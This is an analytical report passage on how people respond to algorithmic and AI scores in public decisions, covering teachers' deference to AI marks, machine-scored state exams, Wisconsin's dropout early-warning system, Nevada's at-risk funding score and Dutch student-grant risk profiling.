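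Trials in American child protection did include such a comparison. Baron and colleagues studied a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with hundreds of social workers, likewise found that people overseeing an algorithm can make decisions more efficient and more equitable. A score can therefore have a beneficial influence on officials who remain free to ignore it.

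A score's influence may also depend on how extreme it is. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. People with the worst scores have the most to lose, and the rate of deference in their cases could be much higher than an average like the Dutch 11%.

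The hypothetical choice also lacked the conditions in which people stop checking. Participants had only three teachers to consider, with the written evaluations and scores in front of them. An official with a hundred files and a score on the cover of each may, like Skitka's students, never look at the evidence that contradicts it. The Dutch results are therefore limited evidence about that kind of automation bias. Habit could matter too, since Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems, and Dutch officials have not had that experience with AI.

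Participants in the experiment also did not have to defend their decision to the dismissed teacher. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up that repeats the design but tells some participants beforehand that they will have to justify their decision, on the theory that this makes people rely less on stereotypes. On a real board, accountability could also increase deference to the algorithm, because a member who must explain a dismissal to a union may find a score described as 95% accurate easier to defend than a personal judgement, as Albright's judges perhaps did.

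## Greek teachers correcting wrong marks from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used marks out of ten to measure how 1,339 working teachers in Greece responded to a wrong recommendation from an AI. Marks can show small changes of mind that the Dutch experiments could not detect, because their participants had to pick one teacher out of three.

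Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark. The exercise also carried a mark of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for about half the teachers, who saw work with four correct answers that deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, who saw work with one correct answer that deserved a 2. Within each group, teachers were randomly assigned to read that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair mark in either direction.

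| Error in the 5 | Who gave it | Average distance from fair mark | Share of the 3-point error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.39 | 54% |
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | AI | 1.59 | 47% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.94 | 35% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | AI | 1.82 | 39% |

This is a same-advice test, and no group of teachers marked the exercise without seeing a 5.

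### The effect of the AI label

Unlike the Dutch participants, the Greek teachers deferred more to the AI than to people, at least when the mark was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label left teachers' marks 22% further from the fair mark. This estimate, equal to 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 marks, or 14%. Both estimates are legitimate because the labels were assigned at random, and the interval around the larger one includes the smaller. The effect is probably around a fifth to a third of a mark.

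These averages do not show how many teachers kept the 5. If every teacher had either kept it or given the full 8, about 46% would have kept the 5 when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI.

In the lenient case, the study detected no difference between the labels, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its interval runs from 0.63 marks closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.41 marks further away, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. It is also uncertain whether the direction of the error matters. By a rough calculation from the two separate estimates, the effect is 0.41 marks larger in the harsh case, give or take 0.56. Goulas and colleagues do find a significant difference in a model that combines both groups, but the evidence that teachers defer to harsh AI marks is stronger than the evidence that they treat harsh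 and lenient ones differently.

### The pull of any mark

The AI label affected teachers' marks much less than the 5 itself did. Although the right answer was practically in front of them, teachers corrected only about half of a harsh error and little more than a third of a lenient one, whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. In the harsh case, they left 1.39 marks of a colleague's error uncorrected, roughly five to seven times the 0.20 to 0.30 marks that the AI label added.

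The likely reason is anchoring. By the measure that Logg and colleagues used, a teacher who would have given an 8 but gives a 6.6 after seeing a suggested 5 has put a weight of about 0.46 on the suggested mark. With the AI label, the weight is about 0.53. Logg's participants gave a similar weight to an algorithm's estimate, but that estimate was almost exactly right, whereas the Greek teachers had a checklist that contradicted the suggested mark.

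Anchoring may not explain all of the shortfall, because teachers' marks vary even without a suggestion. Each teacher first marked a sample exercise unaided, and these marks had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, partly because the exercises differed by subject. Some teachers may also dislike giving any pupil a 2, which would explain why they corrected lenient errors less. Kindness cannot explain the shortfall when the suggested mark was too harsh, because it would have raised marks towards the fair one. A group that marked the same work without seeing the suggested 5 would have shown how much the suggestion contributed.

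When a pupil deserved an 8 but had been given a 5, teachers raised the mark to roughly 6.6 on average if the 5 came from a colleague and 6.4 if it came from an AI. Warning teachers about AI in particular might recover that 0.2-point difference, but the pupil would still be about 1.4 points short.

### Which teachers deferred

In the harsh case, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51 (0.46 marks), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). It had no clear effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those less confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou called it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors.

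Goulas and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article, where they note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another does not establish that the groups differ. The effect also varied with age but not with teaching experience, which is odd because the two usually rise together. The median teacher's self-rating for technology was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so the less confident group probably included many people who thought themselves quite capable. Schools should not use these comparisons to choose who checks AI marks.

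Few of the teachers said they had much faith in AI marking. On the same scale, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can mark fairly, −1.03 on their willingness to let it mark, and −1.33 on whether that would be ethical. Nearly half used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, but only 16% urged colleagues to use it. Three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations were about moral or ethical considerations an AI could miss, such as a pupil having been ill.

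A largely sceptical group of teachers corrected an AI's harsh marks less than a colleague's, so a head teacher cannot count on staff scepticism to protect pupils. The averages do not prove that individual teachers acted against their own views, because a trusting minority could have done most of the deferring.

### Did strictness look like competence?

Goulas and colleagues explain the harsh result by perceived competence. After entering their marks, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the label's effect ran through each rating. For ability, it multiplies two links:

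$$\text{effect through ability} = a \times b$$

Here $a$ is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and $b$ is how much further from the fair mark teachers end up for each extra point of rated ability. The product $ab$ was 0.22 marks, about 73% of the total effect. Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that the AI label raised perceived competence, which made teachers more willing to leave the harsh mark unchanged.

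But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case. That makes $a$ negative, so $b$ must also be negative for the product to be positive. A negative $b$ means that teachers who thought the grader more able ended up closer to the fair mark, whereas the explanation requires them to end up farther from it. Unless adjusting for teachers' characteristics reversed the difference in ratings, the two findings are inconsistent.

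Megalokonomou has publicly explained the result by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The ratings do not support this either, because teachers' opinion of the AI did not depend on whether it had marked too harshly or too generously. They did think less of a colleague who had marked too harshly, which narrowed the gap between colleague and AI. Perhaps teachers are quick to correct a colleague who has been unfair to a pupil and react less strongly when software makes the same mistake, but the experiment did not test this. Teachers gave their ratings after the marks, so they may also have rated the grader to fit a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

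The reason teachers leave harsh marks uncorrected matters for the paper's advice that AI marking tools should signal competence and accountability. If teachers leave them because the AI seems competent, stronger signals of competence would leave more wrong marks uncorrected.

### AI marks in classrooms

Teachers do not usually have a checklist for determining the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on an AI or think more independently.

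*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* describes some of the errors teachers noticed in a Puget Sound pilot. Nineteen teachers used the AI grading tool in 33 classrooms, where pupils submitted 936 pieces of work. In the typical classroom, the AI scored over 90% of submissions. One teacher found that it had scored some pupils out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same ten-point assignment. Another found that it took points off for things not in the marking criteria. Thirteen teachers returned surveys. After weighting, they described the AI's feedback as clear and actionable in 57% of responses and as incorrect or misleading in 18%.

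Teachers who notice a score out of 20 on a ten-point task may still miss a plausible 5 for work that deserves an 8, which is much harder to spot. Some pupils in an eleventh-grade English class provided another check by asking their teacher why the comments were so positive when the score was so low. That check works only if pupils see the AI's comments and score, and have a teacher they can ask.

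Official tests can also encourage teachers to use AI marks. A Texas teacher in The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* recalled using AI to score practice essays for the state exam, reasoning that a machine would score the real ones.

### State tests marked by software

In some American state tests, a score from software stands unless a person checks it or someone complains. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), sets out that state's rules as of September 2025. Software gives the first score for English essays in grades 3 to 8, and trained people re-read 10% of them. Each grade 10 essay gets one score from software and one from a person.

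In summer 2025 a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of them and found that one was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The state's contractor then rescored the affected essays.

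If the faulty scores were in grades 3 to 8 and the 10% sample was random, people would have re-read about 140 of the affected essays. Yet the department learned of the fault while schools were checking preliminary results. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% may not be enough. A larger sample would help reveal a fault, but re-reading 20% would still leave four out of five essays without a second reader. The Lowell pupils got their scores corrected because the state let schools see the results early and a teacher compared them with the essays.

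Texas relies more on schools to request rescoring. The state has used software to score written answers since December 2023, with people reviewing about a quarter of the scores. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests to rescore written answers on the spring reading tests rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, human rescorers raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests.

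Districts presumably chose the scores they doubted, so the one-fifth figure is not the software's overall error rate. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) also reports the state's more reassuring figure, that under 0.5% of written reading answers had their scores changed. That is not an error rate either, since nobody rescored most of the answers.

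The software may be no worse than human scorers. People gave 42% of the scores that were later raised, and software gave 58%. If people had scored about a quarter of the answers that districts sent back, their scores were more likely to be raised than the software's. A higher second score also does not prove the first was wrong. As a judge pointed out in an opinion quoted in News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right. Corrections also happen without AI. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes a larger correction in September, which gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for short typed answers that the scoring engine had not marked.

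Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the 23-fold rise in requests between 2024 and 2026 to districts learning that they could ask. Wrong scores surely did not become 23 times more common. A pupil's chance of a correction has therefore depended unfairly on how well informed the district was. However, a state spokesperson told Menchaca that marking every essay by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. That is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests.

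### England's ban on AI as sole marker

England has stricter rules. In September 2023, Ofqual, the regulator of exams and qualifications, told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules, which require human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). One board, Gateway Qualifications, also applies the ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves (*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, 2023). Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for checking human marking and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. It also warns that students would find it harder to challenge a mark if the reasons for it were unreliable or unavailable. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but kept the same regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

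Critics of this caution note that human marking is inconsistent too. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports research suggesting that many thousands of pupils could have passed the exam, usually taken at 16, if senior examiners had awarded their grades. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and referred uncertain cases to people. That design is promising, and a fair comparison has to count examiners' errors as well as the AI's. But Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, cautions that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that marking is valid. An AI could match examiners on average while marking some groups of pupils less accurately.

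A ban on AI as the *sole* marker does not specify how much a person must do. Williamson considers having people second-mark every answer or only some, and regards how much human involvement accountability requires as an unresolved regulatory question. The Greek results suggest that it matters whether examiners mark the work before seeing the AI's mark. An examiner who sees an AI's 5 first may well give a mark between 5 and the right one, and the result would still pass as a human judgement. The human score on a tenth-grade essay in Massachusetts is a much better safeguard if the scorer has not seen the software's score.

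English exam boards already use a technique that could measure this. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes "seeding", in which senior examiners agree the marks for a set of real answers and the board mixes those answers, unannounced, into other examiners' work. Examiners who stray too far from the agreed marks may have to stop marking and retrain. A board that wanted people to review AI marks could plant answers with deliberately wrong AI marks in the same way, and record how many the reviewers corrected and how fully.

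## Dropout risk scores in Wisconsin schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a tool called the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to predict whether pupils in grades 6 to 9, who are roughly 11 to 15 years old, would finish high school. It gave the predictions to schools and left staff to decide what to do about each pupil. A teacher who doubts an AI's mark can reread the essay, but nobody can check a prediction that a 13-year-old will fail to finish high school until about five years later, when it is too late to help.

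Many American schools have early warning systems, which use school records to pick out pupils who may need help to graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces the spread of these systems to two studies from 2007, which showed that attendance, behaviour and course results could identify likely dropouts in Chicago and Philadelphia. By 2014–15, 52% of respondents to a federal survey had some version of one. Wisconsin applied machine learning to statewide records, partly in the hope of narrowing its racial gap in graduation rates. In 2019–20, over 94% of its White pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black pupils.

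### From school records to a red label

DEWS used more than 40 inputs, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, disability and whether a pupil's family income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Some inputs described the pupil's year group, such as its size and the share of pupils who were not White. Every year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was therefore trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

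The model's output was a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the score became a label:

- Red (high risk): the score plus its margin of error is below 78.5.
- Green (low risk): the score minus its margin of error is above 78.5.
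- Yellow (moderate risk): everything in between.

The margin was about 3 points for most pupils, so red usually meant a score below 75.5. About 11% of pupils got a red label and 6% a yellow one. The main users were high-school counsellors, who sorted incoming ninth-graders by label. The department recommended looking at pupils with red labels first but did not require it.

Pupils could get a red label even if the model predicted that they would probably graduate on time. A score of 75, for example, meant an estimated 75% chance of graduating on time, but it was below the default threshold of 78.5. The department had chosen that threshold early on to balance the number of pupils in each category, and schools could use a different one.

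### Why most red labels were false alarms

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade DEWS labels of about 215,000 pupils with their later outcomes. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red. The researchers concluded that DEWS sorted pupils accurately by risk. But The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time.

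These findings are compatible. Applied to 1,000 pupils, the rates give roughly these numbers:

| Label | Pupils | Graduate on time | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

If a red label counts as a prediction that a pupil won't graduate, it is wrong for 70% of red pupils, the 77 who do graduate. For red and yellow labels together, the figure is 75%. Because most pupils in Wisconsin graduate, even an informative warning applies mainly to pupils who will graduate. A red pupil is still about ten times as likely as a green one not to graduate on time.

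A 70% false alarm rate is tolerable if the school responds to the label by offering tutoring, which does little harm to a pupil who did not need it, but not if staff treat the label as a verdict on the child. Green labels could also mislead, since on these figures more than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time had one.

The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. According to the department, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that about 80% of non-White pupils with scores of about 60 graduated. White pupils with scores of about 35 graduated at the same rate. A school that worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

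The Markup, however, found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils. Both findings can be true if The Markup's rate is the share of eventual graduates who had received a warning. Suppose 750 of 1,000 Black pupils and 940 of 1,000 White pupils graduate, close to the rates in 2019–20. Suppose also that DEWS gives red labels to 400 of the Black pupils, of whom 240 graduate, and to 60 of the White pupils, of whom 45 graduate. A red label is then wrong more often for White pupils (75%) than for Black pupils (60%). But 32% of the Black graduates had a red label, compared with about 5% of the White graduates.

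Which disparity matters more depends on whether the label brought help or stigma. If it brought help, non-White pupils had lower priority for it than equally at-risk White pupils, but if it brought stigma, far more Black pupils who were on course to graduate were stigmatized.

### Did a red label help pupils graduate?

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the label helped by using a regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a threshold. Comparing all red pupils with all yellow ones would not have shown this, because red pupils were at higher risk to begin with. A pupil whose score plus margin was 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got a yellow label, though they were otherwise much alike. If red pupils just below the threshold graduated more often than yellow pupils just above it, the label probably made the difference.

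The comparison covered 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, in districts that logged on to the state's data portal at least once a year. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. If the effect were the same for every red pupil, there would be about 340 more graduates a year in a state with 65,000 pupils per grade. But the data are consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. Including pupils within two points of the line halved the estimate to 2.4 percentage points.

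Nearly a decade of data did not establish that DEWS raised the graduation rates of high-risk pupils, but the interval reached 11.6 points, so a large benefit remains possible. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, therefore overstated them when it reported that DEWS had "no effect" on those rates. The estimate was 1.8 points for non-White pupils and 2.8 for pupils with free or reduced-price lunch. Both are below the overall figure, although the state had designed DEWS largely to help such pupils. The intervals are too wide to establish that these groups gained less.

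The estimate measures only the effect of the label's colour, not of DEWS as a whole. A school that gave red and yellow pupils the same help would show no effect at the line between the two colours, even if DEWS had helped it find the right pupils. The estimate also does not apply to pupils with scores of 30 or 40, who were far from the line and may have needed different help.

The effect is also too small to explain most of the false alarms. A prediction can turn out wrong because the warning brought help that led the pupil to graduate, but even a 5-point effect would account for only about 5 of the 70 graduates among every 100 pupils labeled red.

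Randomised trials elsewhere have produced modest results. In *Getting students on track for graduation* (2017), Faria, Sorensen and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or the share of pupils with low grades. A two-year trial by Mac Iver and colleagues in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. Neither trial ran long enough to establish the effect on graduation.

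In the system that Faria and colleagues tested, schools received a list of at-risk pupils and were supposed to set up a team, match each pupil with suitable help and track whether it worked. Many schools found this difficult. A state that supplies only the list should probably expect a smaller benefit.

### Scoring schools instead of children

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools, year groups and districts, such as average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% of pupils to whom the full model gave the lowest scores, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the lowest-scoring 11% under the school-and-district model. The full model was somewhat better at finding pupils who would not graduate on time.

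They argue that this advantage makes no difference to how many pupils a school can help. Suppose tutoring raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the pupil is already almost certain to graduate. Each model picks out about 4,400 pupils, so tutoring either group produces about 220 more graduates. According to the full model, every pupil chosen by the school-and-district model had at most an 85% chance of graduating, so tutoring could help all of them.

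The argument depends on help working equally well for both groups. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate, it would produce about 215 additional graduates among pupils chosen by the full model and 176 among those chosen by the school-and-district model. But the second group had better attendance and test scores, which Perdomo and colleagues think might make them easier to help.

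Directing help by school has other advantages. Officials don't have to give any child a red label, and they can easily explain why a school with poor results gets more staff. They can also provide smaller classes and better buildings, which nobody can assign to one pupil. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. The Markup reports that in 2011 the department requested $20 million for grants to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. The department began piloting DEWS the following year.

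The school-and-district model overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the test pupils fell outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. A score for the whole school also doesn't help a counsellor with 300 new ninth-graders choose whom to see first. The findings support using school and district data to distribute money in Wisconsin, but they do not show that individual information is useless within a school. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places such as New York City, because it depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income.

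### What staff and pupils knew

The department told schools to treat a DEWS score as a "starting point for inquiry" and to combine it with their own knowledge of the pupil. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, describe user guides and training sessions across the state. Although Knowles designed the model, they openly acknowledge its weaknesses. They cite an unpublished study of Wisconsin principals, which found that the link between the scores and help for pupils was not as strong as it could be.

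The training did not reach everyone. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple School District, told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" The department's guide for schools did not mention that race, gender and lunch status were inputs, and its web page referred only to "demographic attributes". Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, even though a prediction about graduation is weak grounds for such a choice.

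There is little evidence on how far staff deferred to the scores. Clune and Knowles report that DEWS often flagged different pupils from those on schools' own lists, and that many schools paid attention to the differences. This suggests the schools were not simply accepting the output. The Markup suggests the labels may have worsened how staff saw pupils of colour. Selective adherence could produce that result, but nobody tested for selective adherence.

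It is uncertain how many schools used DEWS. Perdomo and colleagues found that around two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year between 2018 and 2021. Of the more than 400 districts, 80 replied to an informal survey by The Markup, and 38% of those reported using the predictions. Someone who logged on may not have used the predictions, and the person who answered the survey may not have known about everyone who did. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged on more, so the share of pupils whose scores someone looked at was probably higher than the share of districts that logged on.

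Most pupils did not know that DEWS existed. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a high school in Kenosha, told The Markup that it makes pupils of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, wrote in The Markup that they were shocked to learn that the state used race to predict who would drop out. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage pupils who were already struggling. Townsend wanted the state to use the data to improve schools in poorer areas instead, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues recommend.

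The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that DEWS was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". In a statement quoted in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, the department added that it used the past to predict the future in order to "change course in the present". This reasonably explains why Black pupils received more red labels, since fewer of them graduated on time, but not why pupils with the same real chance of graduating got different scores depending on their race. The Markup reports that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

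No one knows how much stigma the labels caused. The pupils in The Markup's reports had only just heard of the system, so their own labels could not have discouraged them directly. It is more likely that any harm came from staff expecting less of pupils labelled red. The 4.8-point estimate already includes any such harm, because it combines the good and bad effects of a red label on graduation, but it is an average, so some pupils may still have lost out.

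Because the benefit was so uncertain, schools had little reason to use an overall label when a more specific warning would do. DEWS already gave separate ratings for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test results. A pupil who missed more than 20 days of school, for instance, was rated high-risk for attendance. A counsellor can act on that rating, and a pupil who was absent because of illness can say so. The pupil's race also contributed to the overall score, and neither the counsellor nor the pupil can do anything about that.

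### The scores after 2023

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, about six months after The Markup's investigation. In its letter to districts, the department called this a pause to explore tools that met the "current needs" of staff and pupils, and did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department's website still listed the scores as unavailable and their future as under evaluation. Schools have had to use their own data instead.

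The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) reports that the rate rose for a fourth year in 2024–25. But pupils who graduated on time in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when DEWS was still running, so the increase does not show that schools can do without it.

### Nevada's funding by risk score

Nevada uses a similar score to allocate school funding. It was the first state to include a machine-learning measure of pupils' needs in its funding formula, according to Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*. Software from Infinite Campus uses about 70 pieces of data to give each pupil a score from 50 to 150 for the likelihood of graduating on time. The 20% of pupils with the lowest scores on or around 1 October count as at risk. In fiscal 2025, districts received $3,294 on top of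 a base of $9,414 for each at-risk pupil who was not already covered by other extra funding, such as for special education.

No official reviews each pupil, so the score works more like the fixed weight on value-added scores in Washington than like a recommendation. The human decision was where to set the cutoff. Infinite Campus told Education Week (2024) that it was not qualified to advise states on that, but Nevada kept the company's percentiles. The state had previously counted every pupil eligible for free or reduced-price lunch as at-risk. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* reports that in recent years the number of at-risk pupils fell from over 240,000 to about 63,000, while the extra money for each rose from about $300 to almost $3,000.

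In Nevada, a low score brings money, so the worst mistake is to miss a pupil who needs help. The score identifies 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils and 9% of White pupils as at risk. A similar pattern raised fears of stigma in Wisconsin, but in Nevada it also sends more money to schools that Black pupils attend. Only 39% of Nevada's at-risk pupils attend schools with the lowest state rating, so funding those schools alone would miss most of them.

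Tanner and colleagues think the score is a more precise guide to need than poverty if it predicts graduation accurately. Their evidence is that it picks out pupils with low test results and other known disadvantages. This is weaker evidence than Wisconsin's comparison of its scores with who actually graduated. The Nevada Independent reports that some principals did not know what the inputs were, and so may not have been entering the right data. Principals also struggle to tell what help a low-scoring pupil needs because the weights are not public.

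Schools can also lose the money when a pupil improves. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now reports in *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* that nearly 17,000 pupils lost at-risk status between 2022–23 and 2023–24 because they no longer met the cut-off. The group calls this "punishing success". Some of the change may be ordinary fluctuation, since Tanner and colleagues did not measure whether the extra money had raised anyone's score. Either way, a school trying to pay a tutor loses the same amount. Educate Nevada Now would instead fund pupils whose families receive certain public benefits, because their number changes less from year to year. That would cover 90,000 to 100,000 pupils, so it would either cost more or provide less money per pupil.

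The rule was still law in May 2026. *Bill Draft Request* (2026), from the state's Commission on School Funding, records that the commission voted in March 2024 to remove the fixed fifth and let the state education board decide how many pupils qualify. The commission listed this change among four possible topics for the single bill it may request for a regular legislative session.

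## Risk scores and home visits in Dutch student finance

From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands, gave risk scores to students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents. Its staff used the scores to help choose whose homes to check, and a high score could lead to a visit. DUO took money back from students who did not seem to live where they said.

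### From a score to a fine

The checks followed press reports and questions in parliament in 2009 about students who misused the higher grant. *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an inquiry by the accounting firm PwC commissioned by the education ministry, sets out the original reasoning. Living away from home could be worth about €2,000 a year to a student, and the grant cost the state around €500 million in 2014. DUO planned only about 4,000 visits a year. By aiming them at a high-risk group, it hoped to check about a fifth of the students entering that group and to deter the others.

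Officials from several agencies drew up the risk profile in a workshop, and investigators tried it out on about 80 addresses in 2010. PwC found no risk analysis behind it, and no expert had formally validated it. The formula appears in a later research paper by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{education factor} \times (\text{base score} + \text{correction})$$

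The base score came from a table of the student's age and distance from the parents' address. Younger students and those living closer to their parents scored higher. The correction applied to some students over 20 whose recorded ages did not match. The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education and 0.8 for university. A 23-year-old living 3 kilometres from their parents had a base score of 55. With no correction, the education factor raised this to 66 at the lowest vocational level, which counted as high risk, and lowered it to 44 at university, which counted as medium risk.

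This was a simple scoring rule with weights that people had chosen. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, confirms that the rule used no machine learning or AI.

A member of staff sorted the students in a region by score, looked into individual cases and decided whom to visit. Staff left out students who lived in student houses or care institutions, had a child or lived with a partner. Living with relatives or in a home too small for its occupants counted in favour of a visit. Outside inspectors then went to the address and wrote a report, and DUO staff decided whether the student had misused the grant. Students found to have misused it for the first time had to repay the extra money plus a fine of up to 50% of that amount. Until late 2022, DUO charged the full 50% as standard, so a student who had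 received €2,000 too much owed €3,000. Students could object to DUO and then appeal to a court.

### How the gap grew at each step

DUO did not record students' origins for these checks, so the first inquiries could not measure the disparity directly. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by origin, which Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses. A student has a non-European background here if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

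| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant on 1 February | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Finding of misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Objection (whole calendar year) | 1,290 | 85.2% |

Students with a non-European background got a high-risk score from the profile 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often. They were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

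By a rough estimate from Algorithm Audit's counts, most of the selection gap arose when staff made their selection rather than from the profile. If staff had selected the same share of students from every background within each risk group (high, low and unknown), students with a non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely as everyone else to be selected. The actual ratio was about 6.1. The profile may account for a little more of the gap, because staff started with the highest scores, where these students were especially common. But even if staff had taken all their high-risk cases from the "very high" category, at the same rate for every background, the ratio would have been only about 2.1.

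The 2019 figures are consistent with this. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, largely because DUO often did not know where their parents lived and so could not score them. Staff still selected them 3.6 times as often. PwC had no data on individual students' origins, but it compared neighbourhoods and also found the most consistent skew in staff selection.

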